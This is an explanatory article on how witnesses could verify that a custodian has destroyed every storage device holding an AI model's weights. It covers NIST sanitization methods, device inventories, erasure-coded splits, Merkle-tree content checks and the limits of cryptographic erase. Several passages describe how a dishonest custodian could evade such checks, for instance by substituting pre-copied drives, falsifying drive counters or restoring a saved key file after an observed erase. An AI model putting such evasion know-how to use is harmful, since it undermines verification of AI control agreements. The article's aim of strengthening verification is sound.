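# Verifying the physical destruction of storage that holds AI model weights

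## What a claim of destruction has to establish

An AI model is stored as a set of files. Most of their bulk is the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that then determine how the model responds to a user's input. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the accompanying software and enough suitable chips can run the model. A promise to destroy a model therefore covers every hard disk, tape, flash drive or optical disc that holds the weights, and it fails if one readable copy survives.

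The custodian holds the storage and has promised to destroy it. Witnesses independent of the custodian observe the destruction and test its results. Companies and government offices routinely destroy old drives, and detailed guidance exists on how to do it, but that guidance is meant for owners who want their data gone. Verification is difficult mostly because a custodian giving up a valuable model under pressure may prefer to keep it.

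### The size of the file

Modern models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The size of the file follows from a multiplication:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. Developers can round the weights to fewer bits to save memory, usually with some loss of quality. At four bits per weight, the same model takes up 0.5 TB. Either version fits on a single pocket-sized drive.

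A custodian who secretly kept a copy of the weights would also spend very little on storage compared with the cost of training the model again. *Proof of retention*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model in a commercial cloud costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with redundancy. It puts the thirty-year figure at well under 0.1% of the cost of training the model, which implies a training cost well above $10 million.

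Suppose a site stores a model of one trillion weights somewhere among 12,600 devices: 10,000 flash drives, 2,000 hard disks, 500 tapes and 100 optical discs. A complete copy may fit on just one device, or 0.008% of the total. The custodian may also have split the file across many devices, or kept dozens of full copies for convenience. Even if witnesses watch a machine grind up 12,599 of the devices, they cannot say that the model is gone, because the remaining one may hold a complete copy.

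### Who might demand destruction

Treaty drafts, regulators' orders and company policies cover related matters, but not how to verify that storage holding model weights has been destroyed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems whose development takes more than 10^24 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). A state that already had such a model would have to get rid of it to comply. The draft articles call for independent evaluators inside each state's borders, but they contain no procedure for destroying a model.

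Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, are much more exact about destruction, but they apply their rules to AI chips. Under their draft agreement, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working chip until an international technical body has coordinated the certification of its destruction. States may destroy chips only under oversight and by methods the body has approved, and a destruction certificate records the result. An annex that has not yet been written would supply the details. A state that withdraws from the agreement must move its larger chip clusters out of its territory or permanently disable them. No article requires anyone to destroy weights. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains that it focuses on hardware because software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while the production of AI chips depends on a handful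 of companies.

The draft also leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues concede that it isn't feasible to stop people from using weights that have already been released openly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how governments could check compliance with research bans, likewise allows companies to keep serving their existing models. Destroying weights would matter more if someone trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm simply by running, a situation Scher and colleagues hope to avoid. They argue that controls on training would then no longer suffice and governments would have to control use too. Destroying that model's weights would be the most complete form of such control, although Scher and colleagues do not propose it.

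The US Federal Trade Commission has already ordered companies to delete models. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the agency's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The order covered "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from that data, and the agency's later model-deletion orders use similar language. Wilf-Townsend objects that this is too broad, because a small amount of unlawful data can force the deletion of an entire model, however little the data contributed. He would have courts weigh the defendant's culpability and the hardship on each side. No court had ruled on the remedy when he wrote. The clause also specifies only what the company must delete, not how it must do so or who checks.

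Copyright suits could bring more models before judges. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. It remains unsettled whether weights that can reproduce a book are a copy of that book, and the answer may determine whether many language models are legal. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract from the model's outputs.

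A company might also promise to destroy a model that it is retiring, for instance because the model proved dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the opposite commitment in November 2025, when it publicly promised to preserve the weights of the models it has released. *Proof of retention* points out that a lab could silently delete a retired model and nobody would ever know. Outsiders would also be unable to tell if a lab announced a deletion but kept the file.

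### Three claims in one promise

A custodian who reports that a model is gone is making three claims at once:

- this device held the weights;
- this device is now unreadable;
- no other copy exists.

These claims need different evidence, and evidence for one lends little support to the others. Suppose the custodian of the invented site hands over a flash drive and the witnesses see a machine reduce it to dust. The witnesses now have excellent evidence that the drive is unreadable, but it may have been blank from the start. If it did hold the weights, a tape in another building may hold them too.

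Before a device is destroyed, witnesses have to establish what it held, because destruction removes the evidence. Opening the file is not enough to identify the weights. Language models do not store information in the format of familiar databases, as Lemley and Cooper explain. The weights encode statistical relationships, so a person who opens the file sees a very long series of numbers and no recognizable text. If every device on the site is destroyed, witnesses need not find the weights on any particular drive, but they still need to know that the devices are the ones the custodian actually used and not blank substitutes.

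Whether a device is now unreadable is a question of physics and engineering, and it is the claim witnesses can be most confident about. The answer always depends on who might try to read the device and what equipment they have.

A claim that no other copies exist covers every storage device in the world. The custodian can give the witnesses a list of declared devices, but grinding those devices finer does not rule out an undeclared copy on a device missing from the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that outsiders might be able to learn of every copy, provided that strict and internationally verifiable security had kept the weights inside a particular data center.

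Confidence in a claim of destruction cannot exceed confidence in its least certain part. If witnesses are 99.9% sure that every declared device is unreadable, but only 60% sure that no undeclared copy exists, they can be at most 60% sure that the model is gone, however thoroughly the declared devices are shredded.

### What disposal standards take for granted

Technical guidance on getting rid of data is called media sanitization. A medium (plural media) is the physical material that holds the data, such as a disk platter or a memory chip. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the general guideline for US federal agencies. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which NIST released as a draft for comment in July 2025, defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data on a medium infeasible for a given level of effort.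 NIST issued the final version that September, and its announcement, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (NIST, 2025), gives the same definition. The announcement refers readers to other bodies' standards for nearly all the details of technique, chiefly IEEE 2883, from an engineers' association, and the National Security Agency's specifications.

The strength of a claim of destruction depends on what "for a given level of effort" covers. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a range from a person at a keyboard with no special tools to a party with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, a capability they assume a nation-state could have. Under a treaty the custodian may itself be a nation-state, so witnesses would have to plan for recovery attempts that use those techniques.

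The guideline is for an organization that has confidential data on a device, wants to reuse, sell or scrap the device, and fears that a stranger will recover the data. The July draft assumes that the organization can correctly identify where its information is, and warns that an organization that can't will probably lose control of some of its media. The same organization can own the data, run the shredder and judge the result, and it has no motive to deceive itself.

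When a custodian has promised to destroy a model, witnesses need to guard against the custodian, who knows where the copies are, runs the machinery and may employ excellent engineers. A careless employee might overlook any drive on the site, but a custodian who wants to keep the model will save a drive that holds it and choose a hiding place based on how the witnesses usually search.

### Clear, purge and destroy

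NIST sorts sanitization into three methods, according to the attacker each defeats and the state in which it leaves the device. The July draft defines *clearing* a device as sanitizing every storage location that the user can address, typically by overwriting it or by a factory reset. This protects against someone who reads the device through its ordinary interface, but it can miss storage that the user cannot address. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can address only 900 GB. The drive may place user data anywhere in the 1,024 GB, so an overwrite could miss up to 124 GB, about a quarter of the example model at four bits per weight.

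To *purge* a device is to make recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, while leaving the device potentially reusable. The techniques include erase commands built into the drive, strong magnetic fields for some older magnetic devices, and cryptographic erase, which eliminates the key to encrypted data but leaves the data in place. Purging suits an owner who wants to reuse or sell the hardware, but it gives a witness much less evidence. A drive that has carried out an erase command looks just like one that has not, so the witness must rely largely on a report from the drive or the software. Chandramouli and Hibbard caution that an owner who relies on dedicated sanitize commands must trust the vendor to have built them properly. A witness would also have to trust the custodian, who may have had the drive for years and could have altered it.

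Under the draft, to *destroy* a device is to make laboratory recovery infeasible and leave the device permanently unable to store data. A drive with a hole shot through it may stop working but does not count as destroyed, because a laboratory may still be able to read the undamaged portions. The draft lists disintegration, incineration, melting, pulverizing and shredding as common techniques. It adds that some of these may stop being effective as media become denser and harder, and it advises against pulverizing and shredding for all but the least sensitive data.

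Destruction is the best of the three methods for witnesses because it leaves particles, ash or melted material that they can inspect and measure without relying on the drive's own electronics. However, somebody must be able to physically reach the device. Chandramouli and Hibbard rule out destruction for cloud storage, where the customer typically has no access to the hardware, and suggest that cryptographic erase may be the only option. A custodian with weights in a rented cloud therefore could not fulfill a promise to physically destroy the storage unless the cloud provider took part.

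### Verification and validation

Arms-control writers use "verification" for the whole process of checking whether a party has kept its commitments. The NIST draft uses the word more narrowly, for determining whether the sanitization technique was completed successfully. This involves inspecting the remnants after physical destruction, or, after an erase command, checking the tool's completion status and looking for errors. Validation is the further step of deciding whether the data was effectively sanitized, given the results and the sensitivity of the data.

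Destruction equipment can work correctly and still produce an inadequate result. In one of the draft's examples, a shredder runs without a fault but cuts an optical disc into pieces 50% larger than the organization accepts. The draft also mentions degaussing a solid-state drive, which means applying a strong magnetic field to erase its data. The degausser may run perfectly, but it is unlikely to erase anything, because flash memory does not store data magnetically.

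An organization disposing of its own drives validates its own work and may accept whatever risk remains. When the custodian is the party under suspicion, the witnesses or whoever sent them must decide what risk to accept, and they should set the acceptable particle size before any drive is destroyed. They should also require elaborate sampling of a device's contents by default after clearing or purging. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard consider such sampling unnecessary unless the organization explicitly requires it, which is reasonable for an honest owner with a reliable tool but poor advice for a witness.

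The draft recommends a certificate for each sanitized device, with the manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool, and the name and signature of the person who checked the result. It also notes that if an organization loses track of its media at any point before they reach the sanitization site, the records show only that specific media went through the process, not that all of them did. Even if the custodian of the invented site produced 12,600 faultless certificates, the witnesses would still be relying on the custodian's own list of what there was to destroy.

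## Listing the devices and checking what they hold

Before anyone destroys a device, the custodian gives the witnesses a list of every storage device on the site. The witnesses then check the list and what the devices hold.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of rules on AI chips into two checks, one that declared uses comply with the rules and one that there are no undeclared uses. A list of storage devices belongs to the first check. It also helps with the second, because a custodian with complete records has to falsify them to hide a drive.

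### Where the weights are stored

Many copies of a model are made during its training. Large training runs often break down. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, of which 419 were unexpected failures of chips or servers. Developers therefore regularly save the state of the run in files called checkpoints and restart from the latest one. A checkpoint is much larger than the finished model because it also holds the working figures of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Han and colleagues put a full checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the example model, which is seven times the size of its 16-bit weights. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) measured one checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion parameters at 1,863 GiB (about 2 TB), a third of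 which was the weights, at 32 bits each.

Checkpoints may also be on different hardware from the rest of the project. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. The team saved a checkpoint to high-capacity hard disks every 250 steps and kept the training data on flash storage, so witnesses who inspected only the flash storage would have missed the checkpoints. Searching for one enormous file would also have failed, because in large runs each chip saves its own portion of the model. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes a checkpoint as many different objects spread over many files.

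Operators copy the weights again when the model goes into service. A server typically fetches the model from a remote registry or storage service and then loads it into its AI chips, as *λScale* (2025) explains. Fetching a large file is slow, so some operators keep a copy closer to the chips. *PipeBoost* (2025) describes a serving system that stores the weights in each server's main memory and on its local flash drives. Only the copy on the flash drives remains when the power goes off. Other designs need fewer copies. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a shared pool of memory that lets eight running instances of a 671-billion-parameter model load the same weights, which reduces the flash storage needed for caching. Witnesses can't infer the number of copies from the number of servers, so they need the custodian's engineers to explain the design.

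Storage systems automatically make further copies in case a drive fails. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives two or three copies as the common choices. Backups are additional, and Google Cloud makes them daily, weekly and monthly. It says that a deleted file generally takes about two months to disappear from its active systems, and that the backups containing the file expire within six months. At the example site, the 500 tapes would probably hold backups, and a tape written months before the promise could still contain the weights.

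Failed drives are easy to overlook because they no longer appear in the storage system, but a laboratory may still be able to read them. They also tend to leave the site. Chandramouli and Hibbard treat a drive exchanged under warranty as outside the organization's control if it will not be returned. In *Volume Encryption*, a message to a software developers' mailing list, Stanley recalls a hosting company whose customers leased servers but bought the drives and tapes. When a drive failed, they paid for a new one and disposed of the old one themselves instead of using the manufacturer's warranty. Witnesses should ask for the paperwork on warranty returns as well as any failed drives still on site.

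A custodian who rents cloud storage usually cannot list the devices, because they know the name of the storage folder but not which drives hold it. Google Cloud may keep redundant copies in several regions, and it moves data between facilities automatically when hardware or network conditions change. Unless the provider opens its records, witnesses can only note that a cloud copy exists or existed.

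### Which versions count

A promise to destroy "the model" is ambiguous about which files it covers. The custodian probably has several versions of the weights, most of which would not match each other byte for byte.

| Version | Size for the example model | Relation to the 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | The version in service |
| 32-bit training copy | 4 TB | Gives the 16-bit weights after rounding |
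| Full checkpoint | About 14 TB | Includes the 32-bit copy |
| 4-bit version | 0.5 TB | Rounded further |
| Fine-tuned version | 2 TB | Trained further on new data, so that many numbers shift slightly |
| Adapter | Often under 20 GB | A small file of changes that works only with the original weights |
| Distilled model | Any size | A new model trained to imitate the original's answers |

Compression can go further than the table shows. *BitSnap* (2025) reports a method that shrinks the model's part of a checkpoint 16-fold. At that ratio, the 2 TB of weights would take up 125 GB, which fits on a memory card.

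The promise can list the known versions of the weights, but the custodian can make a new version by changing a single number. The promise therefore also needs a rule that covers derived files, for example "any file computed from these weights that can be used to run the model or a modified form of it, at any precision and after any further training". Without the condition that the file can be used to run the model, the rule would cover every chart and test score the model ever produced, a breadth similar to the one Wilf-Townsend criticizes in the Federal Trade Commission's orders. The promise should also mention unfinished checkpoints, since a custodian who kept one from late in the training run would have to pay only for the remaining training. It should state whether distilled models count, because they may share no numbers with the original and the two sides could reasonably disagree about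 them.

Testing whether a model was derived from the original is harder than testing for an exact copy. Rounding and light fine-tuning leave most weights close to their old values, so comparing the weights one by one will usually reveal a derived model. A custodian could defeat this comparison by reordering the model's internal units, which moves the weights around without changing the model's outputs. Witnesses would then need software that searches for reordered matches.

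### Files split across several drives

Many storage systems protect a file without keeping several complete copies of it. With erasure coding, the system cuts the file into k data pieces and computes m extra pieces, called parity pieces, from them. Under the most widely used scheme, the Reed–Solomon code, any k of the k + m pieces are enough to rebuild the file. *IAPRepair* (2026) gives the formula for a lost piece D*, where D₁ to Dₖ are any k surviving pieces:

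D* = β₁D₁ + β₂D₂ + … + βₖDₖ

The coefficients β depend only on which piece is missing and which ones survive, so anyone who knows the code can work them out.

Suppose the custodian of the example site splits the 2 TB file into eight data pieces, adds four parity pieces, and puts each piece on its own drive. Each piece is 2 TB ÷ 8 = 250 GB, so the twelve take up 3 TB, compared with 6 TB for three full copies. If the witnesses destroy any four of the twelve drives, the custodian can still rebuild the file from the other eight. MinIO's *Erasure Coding*, the manual of a commercial storage product, describes a similar case with sixteen drives and four parity pieces, in which users can still read every file after two servers with four drives between them go offline.

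The witnesses have to destroy at least five drives to prevent a full rebuild, but much of the model may still be readable afterward. In the usual codes, the data pieces are plain portions of the file. If only four pieces survive and all are data pieces, they hold 4 × 250 GB = 1 TB of weights, or half the model, which can be read without decoding. Four surviving parity pieces would be far less useful, because they give only four equations for eight unknowns. In some codes, no piece is a plain portion of the file, as *Optimal Repair of (k+2, k, 2) MDS Array Codes* (2025) notes, so witnesses need to know which kind the custodian used.

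Half the weights would not work as a model. They might still save the custodian part of the cost of training a replacement, though it is hard to say how much.

A file can also be recoverable when every drive is damaged. *IAPRepair* points out that the system decodes each position in the pieces separately, so a rebuild needs eight good pieces at each position, but not the same eight throughout. If a fire ruined a third of each of the twelve drives, but no position was lost on more than four drives, a laboratory that could read the undamaged areas could recover the entire file.

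The device list should show which drives belong to the same group and how many of them are enough to rebuild the data. The safest rule is to destroy every drive in the group.

### Records that make the list testable

For each device, the list should give the manufacturer, model, serial number, type of medium, capacity, location and contents. Witnesses can compare some of these entries with the device in front of them, but that tells them nothing about devices that are missing from the list. For that they need records of what came in and what went out:

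devices expected on site = devices received − devices that left − devices destroyed earlier

Suppose suppliers' invoices list 11,400 flash drives for the example site, and the custodian has papers for 1,350 that staff returned, sold or destroyed. There should be 10,050 on site, but the list has only 10,000. The custodian has to account for the other 50, any one of which may be able to hold the 4-bit version of the model. The explanation may be innocent, such as an invoice for an order that never arrived. Witnesses should get the invoices from the suppliers where they can, since the custodian could have removed a page from the site's copies. Even then, the calculation cannot reveal a drive that someone bought privately and carried in.

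Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend recording a device when it enters the organization, when it leaves the place where it was last used, and when it reaches the site where staff will sanitize it. Their sample certificate has an optional entry for the location of any backups, which should be compulsory when witnesses rely on the certificate.

Equipment that isn't usually thought of as a storage device can also contain storage. A manufacturer's statement of volatility describes which components of a product hold data and whether they keep it when the power is off. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest using these statements to find storage that may contain sensitive data, but warn that vendors describe the details differently. Witnesses can also use the statements to decide what belongs on the list. They can leave off a 32 MB firmware chip, because the custodian would need more than 15,000 of them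 to hold the 4-bit version of the model. A network appliance with a 1 TB flash drive inside should be listed.

Sealed equipment deserves particular suspicion. In *Magnetic media destruction question*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, Garret (2026) recalls testing a Google search appliance in 2001 at JPL, a US space research laboratory. The appliance had indexed the laboratory's internal network, so its drive was full of sensitive data, but the case was sealed and Garret's team had no way to erase the drive. Google sent a technician, who started a hidden "wipe drive" function and admitted that nobody could check whether it worked. After most of an hour, he decided that the process had hung and pulled the plug. He then opened the case with unusual drill bits and gave Garret the drive.

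### A data center that tracked every disk

In the same thread, Leichter (2026) describes from memory how Google's data centers handled disks about 15 years earlier. Staff gave each new disk a unique identifier, visible on the outside, and tracked where the disk went, what it was used for and when it failed. Disks that arrived in working order left the data center only after being destroyed.

Google staff logged each disk twice at the end of its life, once when they decided to retire it and once when they destroyed it. Leichter explains that if the second entry took too long to appear, Google searched for the disk, because it might, for example, have fallen off a cart and slid under a server. If the search failed, Google treated the loss as a security incident. If staff had logged only the destruction, a disk that went missing beforehand would have looked in the log like one still in use.

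Google's later descriptions of its own practice are similar. Wong (2020), in *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, writes that the company scans drives' barcodes and asset tags from acquisition to destruction. Google Cloud adds that metal detectors, cameras and other barriers keep equipment from leaving the data center floor without authorization.

The method is hard to introduce at a data center that is already running. Moffat (2026), replying to Leichter, likes the system for cloud providers but points out that a traditional company data center would usually have to pull drives out of servers and storage arrays to label them. Witnesses could insist on this at the example site and get a good inventory of the drives present that day, but not the history of drives that had already left.

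Google kept its log to catch accidents and theft, but a custodian who keeps such a log can falsify it. The log is still useful to witnesses if it starts well before the promise, when the custodian had less reason to lie. A falsified log would also have to match invoices, repair records and the memories of the technicians who handled the drives. Baker and colleagues list staff interviews and whistleblower programs among the verification methods that need little new technology, but they are unsure how well either works against loyal accomplices.

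### Checking the contents before destruction

The custodian could hand over a drive full of random numbers and call them weights, and nobody could tell by looking. Witnesses can guard against this by asking for a hash commitment in advance. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Once the custodian has published the hash of the weights, they can no longer pass off a different file as the original.

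To check a single hash, witnesses would have to read all 2 TB, which takes nearly three hours on a drive that reads 200 MB per second. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, allows them to check small blocks instead:

1. The custodian cuts the file into blocks of 4,096 bytes, about 488 million in all, and computes the hash of each block.
2. The custodian hashes these results together in pairs, then hashes the new results in pairs, and continues for 29 rounds until a single hash, the root, remains.
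3. The custodian publishes the root.
4. The witnesses connect the device to a reader that they brought themselves, pick block numbers at random and read those blocks.
5. For each block, the custodian supplies the 29 neighboring hashes on the path to the root, 928 bytes in total. The witnesses combine them with the hash of the block and see whether they arrive at the published root.

The witnesses must choose which blocks to check, and only after they have the device. Otherwise, the custodian could load just those blocks. If a tenth of the file were missing, a check of 50 random blocks would fail to detect it only about once in 200 attempts.

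Parity pieces, checkpoints and compressed versions contain different bytes, so each needs its own root. The custodian also has to show how each relates to the committed weights. This is easy for a parity piece, because the witnesses can recompute a few of its blocks from the data pieces.

The commitment connects a device to a file, but the file might not be the model. A custodian could commit to worthless numbers, copy them onto every drive and pass each block check. To rule this out, witnesses must run the committed file and compare its answers with those of the model in service. This is easiest while that model is still running, which is a good reason to fix the hash early. The same model can give slightly different answers on different runs, but Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation.

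Block checks also catch the simplest form of substitution, in which the custodian keeps the 20 drives that hold the weights and hands over 20 blank ones with copied labels. But if the custodian first copied the weights onto the replacement drives, those drives would pass every block check, and the custodian would still have the originals.

Witnesses then have to rely on the device's history. They can compare the serial number on the label with the one the drive reports electronically and the one in the supplier's records. Many drives also record their hours of operation and the amount of data written to them, so a count of 12 hours would be suspicious for a drive that supposedly spent three years in a busy server. A capable custodian could alter the drive's internal software to report false figures, so it is worth opening some drives and comparing the markings on their parts with the manufacturer's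 records.

### Encrypted drives and secret weights

The block check doesn't work on encrypted data, which looks random and matches nothing in the hash tree. A self-encrypting drive poses little problem because it decrypts data as it reads it, so the witnesses see ordinary weights once the custodian has unlocked the drive. If a server encrypted the data before writing it, the witnesses will read only encrypted blocks, and the custodian has to provide the key or decrypt the chosen blocks in front of them.

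A dishonest custodian might try to invent a key that turns random numbers into the weights. Such a key always exists if it can be as long as the data, but a 2 TB key would in effect be another copy of the model. Finding a 256-bit key that does this with a well-tested cipher is not feasible. Witnesses should therefore accept only published ciphers with short keys, and have the custodian commit to the keys at the same time as the root. If a drive has failed or its key is lost, witnesses can't check its contents. They should still destroy it, but record its contents as unverified.

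The custodian may also have a legitimate reason to keep the witnesses from reading the weights. RAND (2024), a US research organization, warns that anyone who obtains a model's weights can abuse the model with almost no restraint. If the witnesses read 50 blocks from each of the site's 12,600 devices, they would see 630,000 blocks. At 4,096 bytes per block, this is at most 2.6 GB, or 0.13% of the 16-bit weights. With 1 MB blocks, they could see as much as 630 GB, nearly a third of the model, so the block size is worth negotiating.

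Alternatively, a machine that both sides have inspected could read the blocks and display only "match" or "no match". It would then go into the grinder with the drives. Both sides would have to trust the machine, since the custodian might have rigged it to report false matches and the witnesses might have rigged it to keep the data. Comparing the model's answers is riskier for the custodian, because the machine then has to load all the weights. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure for this kind of work, but they list building them among the remaining tasks.

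## Why destroying the encryption key is not enough

Grinding up 12,600 devices takes time and equipment, so if the devices hold only encrypted data, the custodian may propose deleting the encryption keys and leaving the data in place. This method, called cryptographic erase, makes the weights unreadable as long as every copy of the keys is gone. Witnesses cannot verify this, so they can accept key deletion in addition to physical destruction but not as a replacement for it.

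### How cryptographic erase works

The technique is most common on self-encrypting drives, which have built-in hardware that encrypts everything the user stores. It works as follows:

1. The drive generates a random number, the media key, which is typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long.
2. The drive encrypts all data with the media key before writing it to the medium, and decrypts it when the user reads it. The user cannot turn this off.
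3. The drive may also encrypt the media key with another key, called the wrapping key, and store only the result. The wrapping key often comes from the user's password. The user can then change the password without the drive having to encrypt all the data again.
4. To erase the drive, the custodian sends it a command, and the drive overwrites the media key or the wrapping key.

If E(key, data) stands for the result of encrypting some data with a key, a drive with a wrapping key stores two things:

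E(media key, weights) and E(wrapping key, media key)

Decrypting the weights requires only the media key. Deleting the wrapping key stops anyone from recovering the media key from the drive, but someone who copied the media key earlier can still decrypt the weights.

Nobody can guess a 256-bit key, because a computer trying a billion billion possibilities per second would need more than 10^51 years to get through all 10^77 or so. But Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that the protection is only as strong as the weaker of the key and the cipher, including how the drive applies the cipher. They also want any wrapping, which encrypts the key with another key, to be as strong as the rest. If the wrapping key comes from a password of eight random lowercase letters, there are only about 209 billion possibilities, and a computer trying 2.5 million per second will get through them in under a day.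 The custodian already knows the password and wouldn't have to guess it.

### The conditions NIST sets

In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard allow cryptographic erase only if the owner encrypted all the data before storing it on the device. They rule it out if someone stored sensitive data and then switched on encryption without first sanitizing the device, or if nobody knows whether that happened. A flash drive often writes the encrypted version of a file to a new location, and the unencrypted version may remain in storage that the user cannot address. If the custodian of the example site encrypted the flash drives only after the model was finished, deleting the keys could leave readable pieces of the weights behind.

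The owner must also know where on the device the keys are and eliminate every copy. This is hard with software encryption, because the programs typically keep their keys in ordinary files or elsewhere on the same device. Chandramouli and Hibbard would combine cryptographic erase with another method unless the owner is confident that every copy is gone.

Copies of keys kept outside the device are another problem. Many organizations back up their keys or place them in escrow, leaving a copy with another party in case the original is lost. The draft advises against trusting cryptographic erase on devices whose keys were copied this way unless the organization is highly confident in how and where the copies were kept. The final version, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, adds guidance on when owners may use externally managed keys and expands the types of keys they may delete for cryptographic erase.

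An honest owner can meet these conditions by keeping good records, but witnesses would be relying on the custodian's records. They should expect backups to exist, because a company that loses its only key also loses a model that cost millions of dollars to train. A custodian who says that nobody ever backed up the key should explain why.

### What a witness can and cannot see

Cryptographic erase purges a device without destroying it, so anyone who finds the key can read the data again. For as long as the weights are worth having, the device stays unreadable only if nobody finds the key or breaks the cipher.

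The US National Security Agency's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (February 2026) is stricter. It lists methods such as disintegration and incineration for each type of storage device, but does not name key destruction. It defines sanitization as removing information from a device so that no known technique can recover it, and says this leaves the device inoperable. Cryptographic erase does not remove the information or disable the device. The manual refers readers to the agency's lists of evaluated products for additional methods, so the omission is not an explicit ban.

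A key is also much easier to hide than a drive. A person could write a 32-byte key on a slip of paper as 64 characters. The 2 TB file of weights is more than 60 billion times larger. Many drives use XTS encryption, which needs two keys, but even if each of the 12,600 devices at the example site had its own pair, all the keys would fit in about 0.8 MB. A custodian could copy them in a moment, years before any witness arrived, without leaving a mark on the drives.

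A drive's report that an erase command succeeded may also be misleading. Chandramouli and Hibbard give a sample of the statement a manufacturer might publish about its drives. In the sample, a drive that finds a defect where it stores a key tries to rewrite that location, continues, and reports success if nothing else has gone wrong. Witnesses would need to ask whether a damaged copy of the key could remain and, if the drive uses several keys, whether the command replaces all of them.

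Reading the drive afterward doesn't prove that the key was destroyed either. Brož, Čierniková and colleagues (2026), in *Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives*, found that recent drives return only zeros after a key change. But a drive could return the same zeros while still holding the old key and all the encrypted data.

### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

Even an honest custodian relies on the drive's manufacturer to make the erase command work correctly. Slides from the Flash Memory Summit (2011), an industry conference, compare the built-in erase commands of nine flash-based drives. One drive reported success without having erased its data, and two others had bugs that made the command work only partially. These drives are very old, but researchers have continued to find faults in newer ones.

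Meijer and van Gastel (2019), in *Self-encrypting deception*, examined nine solid-state drive models from three manufacturers that together made roughly 60% of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018. They studied each drive's firmware (its built-in software) and tried to read locked drives without their passwords.

| Result | Models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | Crucial MX100, MX200 and MX300; Samsung T3 and T5 | Access to the media key did not truly depend on the user's password |
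| Probably compromised | SanDisk X600 | In most configurations, the drive kept a copy of the key that needed no password |
| Depends on settings | Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO | One of the password modes did not protect the key |
| Probably safe | Samsung 950 PRO | It had the same weak mode, but few owners were likely to use it |

The MX100, for example, compared the password with a stored value and then fetched a key that was not derived from the password. Meijer and van Gastel used a debugging device to make the comparison always succeed, then unlocked the drive with an arbitrary password. Many owners had no other protection, because Microsoft's BitLocker software did not apply its own encryption by default when a drive reported having built-in encryption.

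Most of these flaws concern locked drives and do not show that cryptographic erase fails. If a drive really destroys its media key, flaws in how it checked the password no longer matter. Meijer and van Gastel also found no weakness in how the drives they analyzed generated keys. Two of their other findings are more worrying for witnesses.

Old keys can remain on a drive after they are replaced. Flash memory wears out with use, so drives spread writes across the chips, and a new version of a file may not overwrite the old one. On Samsung's 840 EVO, about one update in 20 to the key file went to a new location and left the old version behind. Roughly a week of casual office use would then overwrite it. Meijer and van Gastel recovered an unprotected key from one of these old versions after the owner had set a password. An erase command could leave a key behind in the same way, and a custodian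 who unplugged the drive immediately afterward would preserve it. Samsung told Meijer and van Gastel that drives from the 850 EVO onward no longer move the key file.

Meijer and van Gastel also found that Samsung's drives accepted special commands for copying the key file out of the drive and writing it back. The file was only 64 KB on the 840 EVO. On the T5, the researchers restored part of an older key file and the drive unlocked. A custodian might save the key file before the witnesses arrive, let them watch the erase, and restore the file after they leave. The researchers did not try this on an erased drive, and it would work only if the erase left the encrypted data in place, as cryptographic erase does.

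In replies published by CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of security flaws, Seagate said its certified self-encrypting drives were not affected, while Samsung recommended firmware updates for its portable drives, though an update protects only the drives it is installed on.

Brož and colleagues later tested 38 drives using the drives' documented commands, without looking inside the firmware. They filled part of each drive with a fixed pattern, changed the key and read the area again. Where a drive did not return zeros, it was decrypting the old data with the new key, and the result should have looked random. Five drives returned clearly repeating blocks. On two of these, identical data had produced identical encrypted data wherever it was stored. The key change had therefore left behind some information it should have eliminated. Brož and colleagues consider the flaw very hard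 to exploit, and a custodian could not rebuild a model from such patterns.

The results of the random number tests are potentially more serious. Seven of the 38 drives failed, and two of the seven produced a recurring sequence of values from 0 to 32 on every request. The drives' specification doesn't say whether the media key comes from the same generator. If it does, the custodian might be able to reconstruct the key after the witnesses have watched its deletion.

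Some drives may have no media key. Brož and colleagues excluded 12 of the 54 drives they collected because those 12 supported only a standard that checks the user's password and does not cover encryption. They had repeatedly found such drives marketed as providing hardware encryption. Witnesses can detect these drives by querying their features, if the firmware reports them accurately.

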